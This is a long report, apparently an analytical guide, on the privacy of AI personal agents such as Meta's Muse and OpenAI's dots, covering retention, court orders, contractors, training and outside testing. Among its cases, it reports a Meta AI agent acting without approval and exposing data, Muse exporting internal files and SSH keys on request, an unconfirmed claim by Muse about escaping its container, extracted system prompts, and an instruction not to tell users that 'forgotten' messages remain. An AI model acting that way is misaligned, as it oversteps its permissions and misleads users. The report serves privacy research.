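In the version for customers with zero data retention, the content stays in storage the customer controls. Automated systems check related interactions together for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to show OpenAI the underlying messages.

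OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys the customer controls. It said its staff would have no copy of those keys. In both versions, OpenAI still keeps an image for manual review if a classifier flags it as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report such material.

"Zero" in this arrangement refers to what OpenAI keeps. The customer has to set up storage for the content, so a company that previously kept no transcripts would now have a copy to protect. A thief who broke into that storage, or a court with authority over the customer, could obtain messages that would otherwise have disappeared.

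The customer can see what is in its own storage and log each time OpenAI's system fetches something. But the system has to read the messages unencrypted to compare them, and storage logs don't show what it does with them afterwards. The customer therefore has to trust OpenAI's claim that the system outputs only a category and a severity.

By November, OpenAI's API documentation listed two more arrangements, both of which let OpenAI keep content from customers it had approved for zero data retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI can withdraw a model's eligibility for a particular customer after written notice, then store that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. It may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Staff don't read any of it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing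 severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

The legal exception to Private Retention is hard to reconcile with the August promise about keys. If only the customer can decrypt the logs, OpenAI's staff couldn't review them without the customer's help, even if the law required it. Private Retention may use keys that OpenAI can access, or OpenAI may need the customer to cooperate. Anyone relying on this arrangement should find out who holds the keys.

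### The New York Times preservation order

A court can order a vendor to keep data that the vendor has promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought related cases. The publishers worried that OpenAI was deleting chats that could be evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

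The order affected personal ChatGPT accounts and most API customers. OpenAI said it didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. The service didn't store those API customers' prompts or responses, so there was nothing to preserve, which protected them better than a promise to delete the data later would have.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI then returned to its usual 30-day deletion schedule. It still had to retain the chats it had already saved for the case and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified.

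For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept copies of chats that users had deleted, even though the chats disappeared from the sidebar as usual. This didn't break OpenAI's written promise, because its terms already made an exception for legal obligations. Nothing in the app showed the change, so users knew about it only because the court order was public and OpenAI announced it.

### Why a missing file proves little

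A user might try to confirm a deletion by requesting an export of their data and searching it for the deleted item. Meta offers such an export for its chatbot, Meta AI, but leaves out anything the user has deleted. The item will therefore be missing whether Meta has erased it or only marked it as deleted.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. Finding that the flight is missing changes the odds that Meta erased it as follows:

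odds afterwards = odds before × P(missing | erased) / P(missing | hidden copy)

If the export always leaves out deleted items, both probabilities and their ratio are 1, so the search gives the user no evidence of erasure. But if the flight did appear in the export, the user would know that Meta hadn't even marked it as deleted.

If a user deletes an email about a flight and then asks the agent about the trip, the answer is only weak evidence of whether the vendor erased its own record. The agent might not mention the flight because the vendor erased the record, because the agent's search missed it, or because the agent's software hides deleted items from the model. If the agent does mention the flight, it may have found the details in the calendar, where it had copied them before the user deleted the email.

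A formal request under privacy law legally obliges the vendor to answer, but the vendor still does the searching. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original, so even if an outsider inspected every disk the vendor was willing to show and found nothing, a copy could remain on another disk.

### Making deletion easier to believe

A vendor can delete data stored in many places by destroying the key that decrypts it. The vendor encrypts each user's data with a separate key before copying it to databases and backups. When the user asks for deletion, the vendor destroys the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable. A 256-bit key has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all. The vendor no longer has to find each copy of the data, but it must ensure that no copy of the key survives. This method also misses any copy that wasn't encrypted with that key, such as a log containing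 the plain text of an email.

A vendor could make deletion automatic by encrypting each day's logs with a new key and destroying each key after 30 days. A thief who stole a backup on day 40 couldn't read the logs from day 1. The vendor couldn't read them either, even under a court order, although a court could order it to stop destroying keys from then on.

The evidence of deletion is stronger when the user holds the only key, because the user can then destroy it without relying on the vendor. Meta promised that users would hold the only key to Muse's planned Confidential VM. But if that version still sends data out of the VM for inference and telemetry, as Sheasha says the launch version does, destroying the key won't affect any copies kept outside.

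Audits can cover systems that users can't see. An auditor could choose 60 deletion requests at random and look for remnants in the vendor's databases, logs and backups. If deletion failed 5% of the time, the chance of finding no failures in 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so a clean result would be reasonable evidence of a lower failure rate. But the auditor can search only the systems they know about, and the result applies only to the period they examined.

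Existing audits may not cover a particular product. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* reports an independent examination (SOC 2 Type 2) of the company's security, confidentiality and privacy controls for the API and ChatGPT's business products. It doesn't list personal plans, where dots launched.

Another approach is to avoid storing the data at all. "Stateless" software reads an email in memory, returns the answer and writes nothing to disk. If it runs in a trusted execution environment, attestation can show a reviewer which program handled the email, and the reviewer can check whether that program saves anything. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers something close to this. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the service decrypts prompts only inside protected hardware and doesn't keep them after inference. OpenAI is exploring similar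 techniques. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that encryption and attestation can support safety monitoring as well as privacy.

A personal agent can't be entirely stateless, because its owner expects it to remember things. But a vendor could run inference on stateless servers and encrypt the agent's memory with a key that the user holds. The vendor would then have only one lasting copy of the flight confirmation, and the user could make it unreadable by destroying the key.

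### Data already used in training

Deleting a chat from a training set keeps it out of future training runs, but it doesn't change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights. Each example changes many of them slightly, and later examples change the same weights again. No single part of the model holds the chat, so the vendor can't remove it as it would delete a file.

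The surest way to remove a chat's influence from a model is to retrain the model without it, but this is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. These are hard to verify, because a model that no longer repeats a fact when asked one question may still reveal it when asked another. A vendor can also filter a model's answers, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

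Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Details in a single email, such as a booking reference, might appear only once, so most single emails probably leave little in the model that anyone could recover. But users can't confirm this for their own email.

Turning off training works best before the agent handles anything private, because OpenAI applies the choice to new conversations. The privacy company Incogni warns that opting out doesn't remove information a model has already absorbed (cited in Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

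## Staff, contractors, partners and others who may receive the data

The longer a vendor keeps a copy of an email, the more chances other people have to read it. Some of them work for the vendor, but the copy may also reach a call-centre worker, a payment company, a court or whoever buys the vendor.

### The vendor's own staff

Meta's engineers run the computers that host each Muse user's virtual machine. Whoever controls the host can generally read a virtual machine's memory and disk unless the hardware encrypts them. David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged this in an interview with WIRED when Muse came out. According to SiliconANGLE's account of the interview, Meta's policies bar the company from looking inside users' machines, but it technically could.

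Users can't verify Meta's claim on this point. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) doesn't say which employees could get access, who would have to approve it or how often it happens. Muse shows its owner what Meta calls a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. An engineer who copied the disk from the host wouldn't be using Muse, so the trail probably wouldn't include the copying.

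Google's Access Transparency gives eligible business customers a log of when Google staff accessed their content, with a reason for each access. Google writes the log and could leave something out, but customers can compare an entry with the support request that supposedly explains it.

A policy against looking at user data also doesn't help if a mistake exposes the data to the wrong employees. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that an AI agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident, which isn't known to have involved Muse.

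Another customer could also receive data by mistake. According to Paul, Muse sent Meta employees messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered, and some feared it was mixing up accounts. The model may have invented the contents of these messages, as Meta staff concluded it had done with the bank balances in a similar message. But in a real mix-up, the person whose data leaked would see nothing unusual, so only the person who got the wrong message would have a reason to complain.

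### Contractors who make calls and read chats

In September, just after Muse gained the ability to phone US businesses, Meta tested a version in which people in call centres placed some of the calls. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an internal post announcing that Muse could now pass a request to "a trained human agent, who places the call and works it through". Meta turned this on for half of its employees, who had to join an opt-out group to avoid it, according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

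Meta had a practical reason to use human callers. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI, and a Meta vice president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. But a contractor who phones an insurer may need the user's policy number and date of birth, and one who books a medical appointment learns what kind of doctor the user is seeing. Koebler reports that one tester found out only afterwards that a person had made the call, and worried about what they had shared thinking an AI would make it.

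Meta told employees that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe. One employee replied that training "is not a [security] mechanism". The vice president admitted that it "was a miss" to start without proper disclosures and said Meta had rolled the feature back for now. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and had the proper disclosures.

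Both articles describe a test on employees, so they don't establish that contractors ever made calls for members of the public. Muse returns a transcript and a summary after a call, but a user would have trouble finding out whether a person or a machine spoke, because the transcript looks much the same either way. The transcript is more useful for checking what the caller disclosed. One employee read his transcript and found that the contractor had made a racist reference.

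Other contractors read chats and rate the model's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of them and that they can see whole ChatGPT conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a summary of the user's memories can appear above the prompt, sometimes including what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live.

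When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published. Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats.

Project Lily covers ChatGPT conversations, and it is unclear whether its reviewers also see the work of dots. The same setting controls training on both, so owners who have left it on should probably assume that a reviewer could read an email their dot has quoted.

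Meta has used contractors to review chats with Meta AI, its older chatbot. In 2025 four contract workers told Business Insider that they repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. Users had typed some of this into their chats, but Meta had also placed personal data beside the chat histories. One worker estimated that more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week contained personal information, though their projects may have involved unusually personal chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information.

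Meta's disclosures vary between products. A Meta privacy notice for Quest headsets says that trained reviewers may process stored voice recordings. The Muse announcement mentions training but not reviewers. The public learned of both Project Lily and Muse's human callers from leaked internal material, and users would have been unlikely to discover either through their own tests.

### Training, and why removing names isn't enough

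*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default. The table compares the main agents. The entry for Muse is an inference, since Meta says only that people can opt out.

| Agent or plan | Training on conversations | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | Apparently on by default | Opt out |
| Dots and ChatGPT, personal plans | On by default for eligible content; some connected data excluded | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
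| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Off by default | Check that the administrator hasn't changed it |
| Claude, personal plans | Depends on the user's setting | Turn the setting off |
| OpenClaw and other self-hosted agents | Depends on the model provider | Read the provider's terms, or run a local model |

A company's mailbox therefore gets a better default from OpenAI than a private one, although the private one may well contain more intimate letters.

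Vendors try to reduce the harm by removing identifying details. OpenAI says in a privacy document that it separates conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying information before using the conversations to improve models. On its consumer privacy page, it promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". A model called Privacy Filter does some of this work. Constantin notes that OpenAI warns on the model's page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

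A filter can recognise a phone number by its format and many names from their position in a sentence. It has a much harder time with "I'm the only vet in the village", which contains no name or number but identifies one person to anyone who knows the village. Ordinary details can do the same in combination. Suppose a chat reveals a home town shared by 1 in 10,000 Americans, a job held by 1 in 500 and a medical condition that affects 1 in 100. Out of 330 million people, the expected number who match all three is

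330,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/500 × 1/100 = 0.66

so the person who wrote the chat may be the only match. The calculation assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't, but a long chat usually contains many more than three. A filter that removed every such detail would also remove most of what makes the chat useful for training.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li tested whether people could be identified from real transcripts published without their names. Anthropic had published 1,250 such transcripts of interviews about AI that its software conducted with professionals. Using widely available language models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases identified the person. The sample is small, and scientists are easier to find than most people because their work is online. But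 an interview about someone's job contains much less about their private life than a chat in which an agent has quoted their email.

The memory summaries in Project Lily make this problem worse. A reviewer who gets one chat about a sister's wedding may learn little about who wrote it, but the summary above it could supply the user's region and other interests. Users can read their own memory summary in ChatGPT and judge how identifiable it makes them, but they can't see what the filter left in the version a reviewer read.

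### Companies that handle part of a task

A subprocessor is a company that handles data for the vendor under contract. A hotel or a payment firm usually has its own relationship with the customer and applies its own terms. One request to an agent can involve both kinds of company.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a wedding invitation in their email, book a hotel nearby and add the trip to a planning app. The table shows the likely recipients of the user's data.

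| Recipient | What it may receive | Whose terms apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model host | The invitation and the request | The vendor's, including its contract with the host if another company runs the servers |
| Search service | The town, the dates and perhaps the venue | The search company's, or its contract with the vendor |
| Hotel | The guest's name, contact details and dates | The hotel's |
| Payment firm | The amount, the hotel and billing details | The payment firm's |
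| Planning app's developer | Whatever the agent puts in its request | The developer's |

Muse can pay with Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works once, so a hotel, for example, never gets the user's real one. This protection doesn't depend on the hotel's honesty, because the number can't be used again after the payment, even if someone steals it. Stripe still learns which hotel the user paid and how much. Meta has also announced support for Shop Pay and 1Password, each of which would involve another company in some tasks.

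Users can check parts of this chain. The confirmation shows which name and address the hotel received, and the payment record shows the amount. The search query is harder to see unless the agent displays it. OpenAI's published list of subprocessors shows which companies may receive data, but not which of them received the invitation.

Add-on developers are the hardest recipients to assess, because there are so many of them and anyone can become one. Over four months, Jaff, Wu and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT made by outsiders) for *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (2024). These contained 2,596 distinct Actions, the links through which a GPT sends data to an outside service. The researchers used a language model to work out from each Action's description what data it collected, then compared the result with the developer's privacy policy.

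Only 5.8% of the Actions, or about 150, clearly disclosed their data collection. Some collected data that OpenAI's rules prohibited, such as passwords. When a GPT had several Actions, they shared one conversation, so one Action could receive data the user had meant for another. The researchers estimated that this could expose an Action to up to 9.5 times as much data as it would collect by itself.

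The study is more than two years old, and OpenAI has since moved to a different system of apps, so the 5.8% may not describe the add-ons that dots use. It also measured what data Actions were set up to request, and a developer might discard that data immediately. The shared-conversation problem applies more directly to today's agents, since an agent that plans a trip has the mailbox, the calendar and the planning app in the same context. The model could include the wedding guest list in a request to the planning app just because it treated the list as relevant.

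Before enabling an add-on, a user can read its privacy policy and, in some products, the list of fields it accepts. A field called "notes" or "context" is a reason for caution, because the model can put anything in it.

### Courts and governments

In the United States, police can generally get basic account details with a subpoena, but they need a warrant for the content of stored messages. Congress wrote the main federal law on this, the Stored Communications Act, in 1986 with phone and email companies in mind, and courts have had little occasion to apply it to an agent's memory file or screenshots. A court can also forbid a vendor from telling users about a demand for their data.

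Using an agent can give investigators a second company from which to seek a user's data. If Google holds an email and OpenAI holds a chat that quotes it, a warrant served on either company may produce the text. The agent vendor's copy may outlast the original and be easier for an investigator to use, since the agent has already picked out and summarised what matters.

In a civil case, an opposing party usually has to request a user's private messages from the user, because the law stops providers from disclosing message content in response to a civil subpoena. This protection is weaker when the vendor is being sued. In the *New York Times* case, which had already led to the preservation order, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Judge Stein upheld the disclosure order in January 2026. A protective order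 restricts what the publishers' side may do with the chats, but the people who wrote them had no part in the case. Their privacy depends partly on how well OpenAI removed identifying details from free text.

OpenAI and Meta both publish transparency reports, which give the number of government requests over a period and how often the company handed over data. Readers can use them to spot a sharp rise in requests or a company that almost never refuses, but users can't learn from them whether anyone requested their own data. US companies may report secret national-security demands only in broad bands such as 0–499, so a reader can't tell whether there were none or several hundred. The reports also generally leave out civil cases, so someone who relied on them might never learn of the 20 million chats.

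Companies compile their own figures on government requests for user data, but outsiders can sometimes compare a report with court records after a judge unseals a warrant. Meta publishes its reports months after the period they cover, so figures that include Muse's first months probably won't appear until 2027. Unless Meta lists Muse separately, readers won't be able to distinguish requests for Muse data from those for Facebook or Instagram data.

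### When someone buys the vendor

Character.AI, which offers AI companion chatbots and was once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its assets included its users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026).

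In early December a buyer won Character.ai at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company told users that the service would keep running and that their data would move with it. The sale excludes the accounts and data of people under 18, but the chats of adults who had confided in a companion for years would pass to a company they hadn't chosen.

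Section 363 of the US bankruptcy code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets with the court's approval. If the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer personal data, the court looks more closely at a sale that would break the promise and appoints an ombudsman to advise it on how the sale would affect customers. Many companies avoid this by stating in their policies that data may move to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy. Users can look for that clause before they sign up. Bankruptcy filings are mostly public, so outsiders can follow such a sale more closely than an ordinary takeover, which may not require court approval.

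The buyer of an agent company could get users' old chats and, if the sale included the company's app registration and stored refresh tokens, might also be able to keep reading their mailboxes. Google's policy for apps with broad access to Gmail allows a developer to transfer user data in a sale only with the user's explicit prior consent, but the tokens can work without that consent. Users who hear about a sale may therefore want to remove the app on Google's permissions page, although the buyer would keep any existing copies of their data.

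### People who never agreed

Other people wrote much of what is in a user's mailbox. When a user connects Gmail to an agent, Google asks only that user for consent, and the token then gives the agent access to every message that relatives, clients or patients have sent the user. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that people who don't use Muse may still end up in its memory and have no way to opt out. Muse also maps its users' contacts, which adds to the concern.

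Avoiding agents gives a person limited protection, because the people they write to may use them. If a share *a* of people have connected their mailboxes to an agent, and someone writes regularly to *n* people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of those people has connected a mailbox is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. Paul reports more than 10 million downloads of Muse, which would be about 3% of the US population if each download were by a different American. With 30 regular correspondents, the chance would be 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. Not everyone who downloads Muse connects a mailbox, so the figure for Muse alone is lower. But people's friends tend to resemble each other, so the chance could be much higher for someone with many friends in the technology industry.

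There is a reasonable case that users may share their own mail. A person who receives a letter can normally show it to a spouse, a lawyer or a secretary without asking the sender. Most people also accept that an email provider scans their messages for spam, and an airline has no obvious reason to object when software reads its flight confirmation. An agent that needed permission from every correspondent could hardly work, since a mailbox with 40,000 messages may involve thousands of senders, many of whom would never reply.

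A lawyer or secretary usually has duties of confidentiality, which also protect the people whose letters they handle, but an AI agent may not. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, has criticised Muse as a means of gathering data. In EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. If an agent has no such duty to its own user, people who write to that user can expect even less from it.

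A vendor may hold mail from millions of people, while a secretary sees only one employer's. If twenty friends each know one part of someone's divorce, a vendor that serves all twenty could hold nearly the whole story. Meta's separate virtual machines help prevent this, because one user's Muse can't open another's files. But training combines material from many users, and any lessons that Muse shares across users might too.

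Privacy International, a British charity, asks in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* what happens to the data of a user's family and employer. Employers have more control than relatives because an administrator can block an agent from the company's mail, while relatives can't stop a user's agent from reading the messages they send that user.

The case for sharing a message with an agent seems strong when the agent reads it to do a job and the vendor keeps nothing afterwards. The case is much weaker when the vendor stores the message for years, shows it to contractors or trains on it, because the right to show someone a message doesn't clearly include the right to let a company build products from it.

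People who email an agent's user can verify almost nothing about how the agent handles their messages. An email address doesn't reveal whether an agent reads the mailbox, and the sender gets no notice when one does. Data-protection law may entitle some people to ask a vendor what it holds about them, but they would first have to find out which vendor the recipient uses. For a sensitive message, the practical option is to ask the recipient before sending it whether an agent has access to the mailbox.

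## Testing an agent from the outside

A reviewer who can't see inside the vendor's systems can still find some of the places a user's data goes. They can record what leaves the user's phone, inspect the app and read any files the agent makes available. They can also plant invented data and see whether it turns up elsewhere.

### Capturing network traffic

Apps normally encrypt what they send, so a plain recording shows which servers an app contacted and how much it sent, but not the content. To read the content, testers use an interception proxy such as the free program mitmproxy:

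1. The tester installs the proxy's certificate on the test device, which makes the device accept the proxy in place of the real server.
2. The app opens an encrypted connection, which ends at the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the data, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server.

The tester can then search the copied traffic for anything they typed or had on the screen. Some phone apps accept only their own vendor's certificate, so they won't connect through a proxy. Unless the tester modifies such an app, they can see only the destinations and volume of its traffic.

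Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used mitmproxy on the ten most popular AI search assistants for the Chrome browser, which had nearly 11 million installs combined. They opened 20 websites with each assistant. Ten were public sites, such as CNN and Amazon, and ten were private spaces where the researchers used their own accounts, including Gmail, a bank and a university health portal. On each page they asked the assistant for a summary, then asked about something the page displayed.

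| Assistant | Installs | What it sent to its vendor | What it sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sider | 4 million | Page text, Google search results | User and chat identifiers to Google Analytics |
| Monica | 2 million | Page text, Google search results | A few requests to Microsoft's translator |
| ChatGPT for Google | 2 million | Not described | Questions and page text straight to ChatGPT |
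| Merlin | 1 million | Page text, form entries, search results, chat history | Identifiers and the user's exact questions to Google Analytics |
| MaxAI | 800,000 | Page text, chat history | Page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company |
| Perplexity | 500,000 | The page's address | Not described |
| Harpa | 400,000 | Page text, chat history | Page addresses to Mixpanel |
| Wiseone | 90,000 | Page text, after asking permission on each new site | Not described |
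| TinaMind | 50,000 | The visible part of the page | User and chat identifiers to a Google analytics address |
| Copilot: AI Assistant | 30,000 | Page text, chat history | Not described |

Merlin was the only assistant that recorded what users typed into forms, and it collected a Social Security number from a tax refund page. Several assistants sent medical records from the health portal to their vendors, including Harpa, despite the promise on its Chrome store page that "we do not collect or sell userdata". Perplexity avoided this because its server fetched the page itself and couldn't get past a login.

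Some private pages were protected only by chance. The assistants did badly on Netflix, Tinder and the Chase bank site because they couldn't read parts of the pages' structure, and a software update could change that. The paper is also inconsistent about which assistants took entire pages. Its results describe Harpa doing so on all 20 sites, while its conclusion lists both Harpa and Copilot.

The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles. They posed as a rich man from southern California, born in 1989, who loved horses, revealed these details through searches, and then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about him. Four assistants could identify all five attributes. But Sider and Monica also answered yes to the questions about his age and horses in a control run, where the researchers had told them nothing, so their yes answers to those two questions could have been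 guesses.

Traffic capture can show what an assistant sends to its vendor's server, but not what happens to the data after that. Nine of the ten assistants sent questions to their own vendor first, and the vendor's server could then call another company's model. The researchers could see only the first transfer, and they couldn't tell whether deleting a chat in the app removed the vendor's copy.

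### Why capture shows less in the cloud

The audit covered extensions as they were in early 2025, and any of them may have changed since. Agents also come in more forms now. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes agents that browse from the cloud, from an extension, or from a browser built around the agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Vekaria and colleagues judged Perplexity's extension the most privacy-friendly of the ten, but that result doesn't transfer to Comet, the company's agent browser, which has far more power. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no published third-party testing of Comet.

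A proxy can still inspect an extension's traffic because the page passes through the user's computer. With Muse or a dot, the phone handles only the user's request and the agent's answer, while the email moves between servers. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese technology report, explains that Muse's browser can also run on a separate virtual machine. If Meta passed the email to another company, the phone's traffic would look the same.

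Capturing network traffic from the phone and Mac apps is still worthwhile because it can reveal an upload that the user didn't ask for. A tester can leave the phone idle for an hour with a permission on, then for another hour with it off, and compare how much data the app sends.

Testers can also run the website that an agent visits. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers built a test website, gave every agent the same instructions and recorded the connections, web requests and actions on the page to tell the agents apart. The same setup can show a tester every word that a cloud agent types into a form, but not what the vendor sends to anyone else.

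An agent can also reveal private information without typing it. *AgentTell* (2026) studies cases where an agent learns a private fact on one website and its actions on a second website reveal it, even though the user has forbidden disclosure and the task doesn't require it. For example, an agent that has read an email about a diabetes diagnosis might book a hotel and tick an optional box for a diabetic breakfast. The hotel would learn about the diagnosis, but a search of the traffic for the words in the email would not detect the disclosure.

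### Inspecting the app and the agent's files

An app's package shows which permissions it can request, what outside code it contains and often which servers it contacts. The Merlin extension's background program included a Google Analytics script, and the MaxAI extension inserted Mixpanel's script into the pages people visited. A reviewer could have found both scripts by reading the code before using the extensions. But code in a package may never run, and a cloud agent's most important programs are on the vendor's servers rather than in the package.

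Users can get Muse to show them much more than the phone app does. In September 2026 a user asked it to archive every file it could access and send the archive to Google Drive, and it did. *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026) describes the archive, which was 6.8 GB when unpacked. It contained system files, about 20 internal guides, memory files, agent logs and some SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to computers. Muse keeps its memory in ordinary text files, including a short sheet of facts and preferences and a dated file for each day.

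James reported the export to Meta's bug bounty because an ordinary conversation had been enough to get internal files out. He hasn't established whether the keys worked or what they would have opened. The archive also contained Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but James searched for code that started it and found none. Muse used only a sandboxing tool that came with Codex, to process video without network access. A reviewer who saw Codex in the archive, along with a list of model providers that mentioned an OpenAI model, could easily have read too much into the files and concluded that Muse sends its users' data to OpenAI.

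An agent's statements in chat are weaker evidence than its memory files. In James's chat, Muse made a claim about escaping its container, which he did not confirm. Opening the memory files is therefore a more reliable way to learn what Muse remembers than asking Muse. Owners of dots can't open memory files to check.

A tester can learn more from an export by controlling what went in. Suppose they give an agent 50 invented facts, then sort everything in the export into items they supplied, conclusions the agent drew and items they can't explain. "Is probably worried about money" would be a conclusion if no planted email mentioned worry. An unexplained item deserves a closer look because it might have come from another account or been invented by the model. The comparison misses whatever the vendor leaves out of the export, such as safety records.

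### The TIME and WIRED inspections of Muse

In early October, WIRED and then Time reported on Muse's internal instructions, the prompts that guide the model's behavior. WIRED's material came from Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who had extracted the prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) covered WIRED's findings on 4 October in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data*, and Time published its own analysis two days later.

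Any user can read the instructions without breaking into the system, by opening files and session logs in Muse's file browser. Singleton wrote on X that Meta wants people to see the files Muse writes and to "explore the internals of the system". Meta has also said that it intentionally lets users export these files and that this is not a breach. Time doubts that most users know the files exist.

Muse has instructions to keep "a page for every person in the user's life" and to update the pages every hour. These people include relatives, colleagues and anyone else mentioned in the chats, messages and emails Muse has read. Each page has sections for facts, history, the relationship, things in common, unfinished matters and ways to strengthen the relationship. A friend's page might include their birthday, a settled quarrel, a planned house move and a suggested way to start a conversation. Muse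 is supposed to leave a section empty rather than invent something.

Muse also profiles its own user. Its instructions are to work out goals that users "have not said out loud" and which kinds of prompting they respond to, for example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Muse analyses the day's conversations every night. Joshi told WIRED, "they're trying to know you like a friend, which is honestly pretty creepy."

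A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute Time's findings and said Muse "remembers what matters most to you", including information about other people that users choose to share, so that it can be a helpful assistant.

The "shared lessons" involve data that leaves a user's machine. According to the instructions, Muse agents on different virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons", such as when a nudge is most persuasive, and must remove names and other identifying details before sharing them. Meta told Time that the lessons are de-identified and used to improve the product "rather than being shared directly between individual VMs".

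Both descriptions could be true if agents send their lessons to Meta and Meta passes on the useful ones. What Muse learned from one person's mailbox could then shape how it treats other people, even though each person's machine is isolated. People's privacy would depend on how well each agent removes identifying details, which is as hard here as with training data.

When a user asks Muse to forget something, the message in which they first mentioned it may stay in the chat. Time also found an instruction for Muse not to tell the user that "their original messages may remain visible", and not to present this as a failure to erase. Meta replied that people control their Muse and can always tell it to "forget" specific things.

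Someone who asks an agent to forget a diagnosis probably wants the record gone. If Muse follows this instruction and confirms that it has forgotten without mentioning the old message, that person has no reason to scroll up and delete it. Meta's reply doesn't address this problem. The instruction may still be innocent, since Meta isn't hiding the message, which is in plain view, and a warning after every request might confuse people about what Muse will use in future.

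### What instructions can establish

An instruction is good evidence of what Meta wanted Muse to do but weaker evidence of what Muse does, because language models don't follow every instruction. Muse has a rule against inventing details about people, but Meta staff said it made up the bank balances it sent to an employee. Muse may likewise skip some hourly updates or leave a name in a shared lesson.

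The table separates what the instructions contain from what a user could observe.

| Topic | What the instructions contain | What a user could observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on contacts | An hourly update for each person | Whether a page on an invented friend appears, and when it changes | Copies outside the user's machine |
| Nightly analysis | A review of the day's conversations | New entries in the memory files the next morning | Whether Meta's staff see the results |
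| Shared lessons | An order to remove names first | Possibly a draft in the files | What Meta received, and who else's agent used it |
| Forgetting | An order not to mention the remaining message | The message in the chat, and any trace in the files | Logs and backups |

Researchers also accessed 6,800 Muse conversations that users had shared, some containing internal company documents, according to *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026). Meta suspended the sharing feature on or shortly before 20 October.

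The researchers found the chats through public records. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that each shared chat had its own web hostname, made up of a descriptive title and a random identifier. The identifier was hard to guess, but both parts could appear in searchable records from DNS, the system that converts hostnames into network addresses. So anyone who searched those records could find chats that their owners may have meant to share with only one friend.

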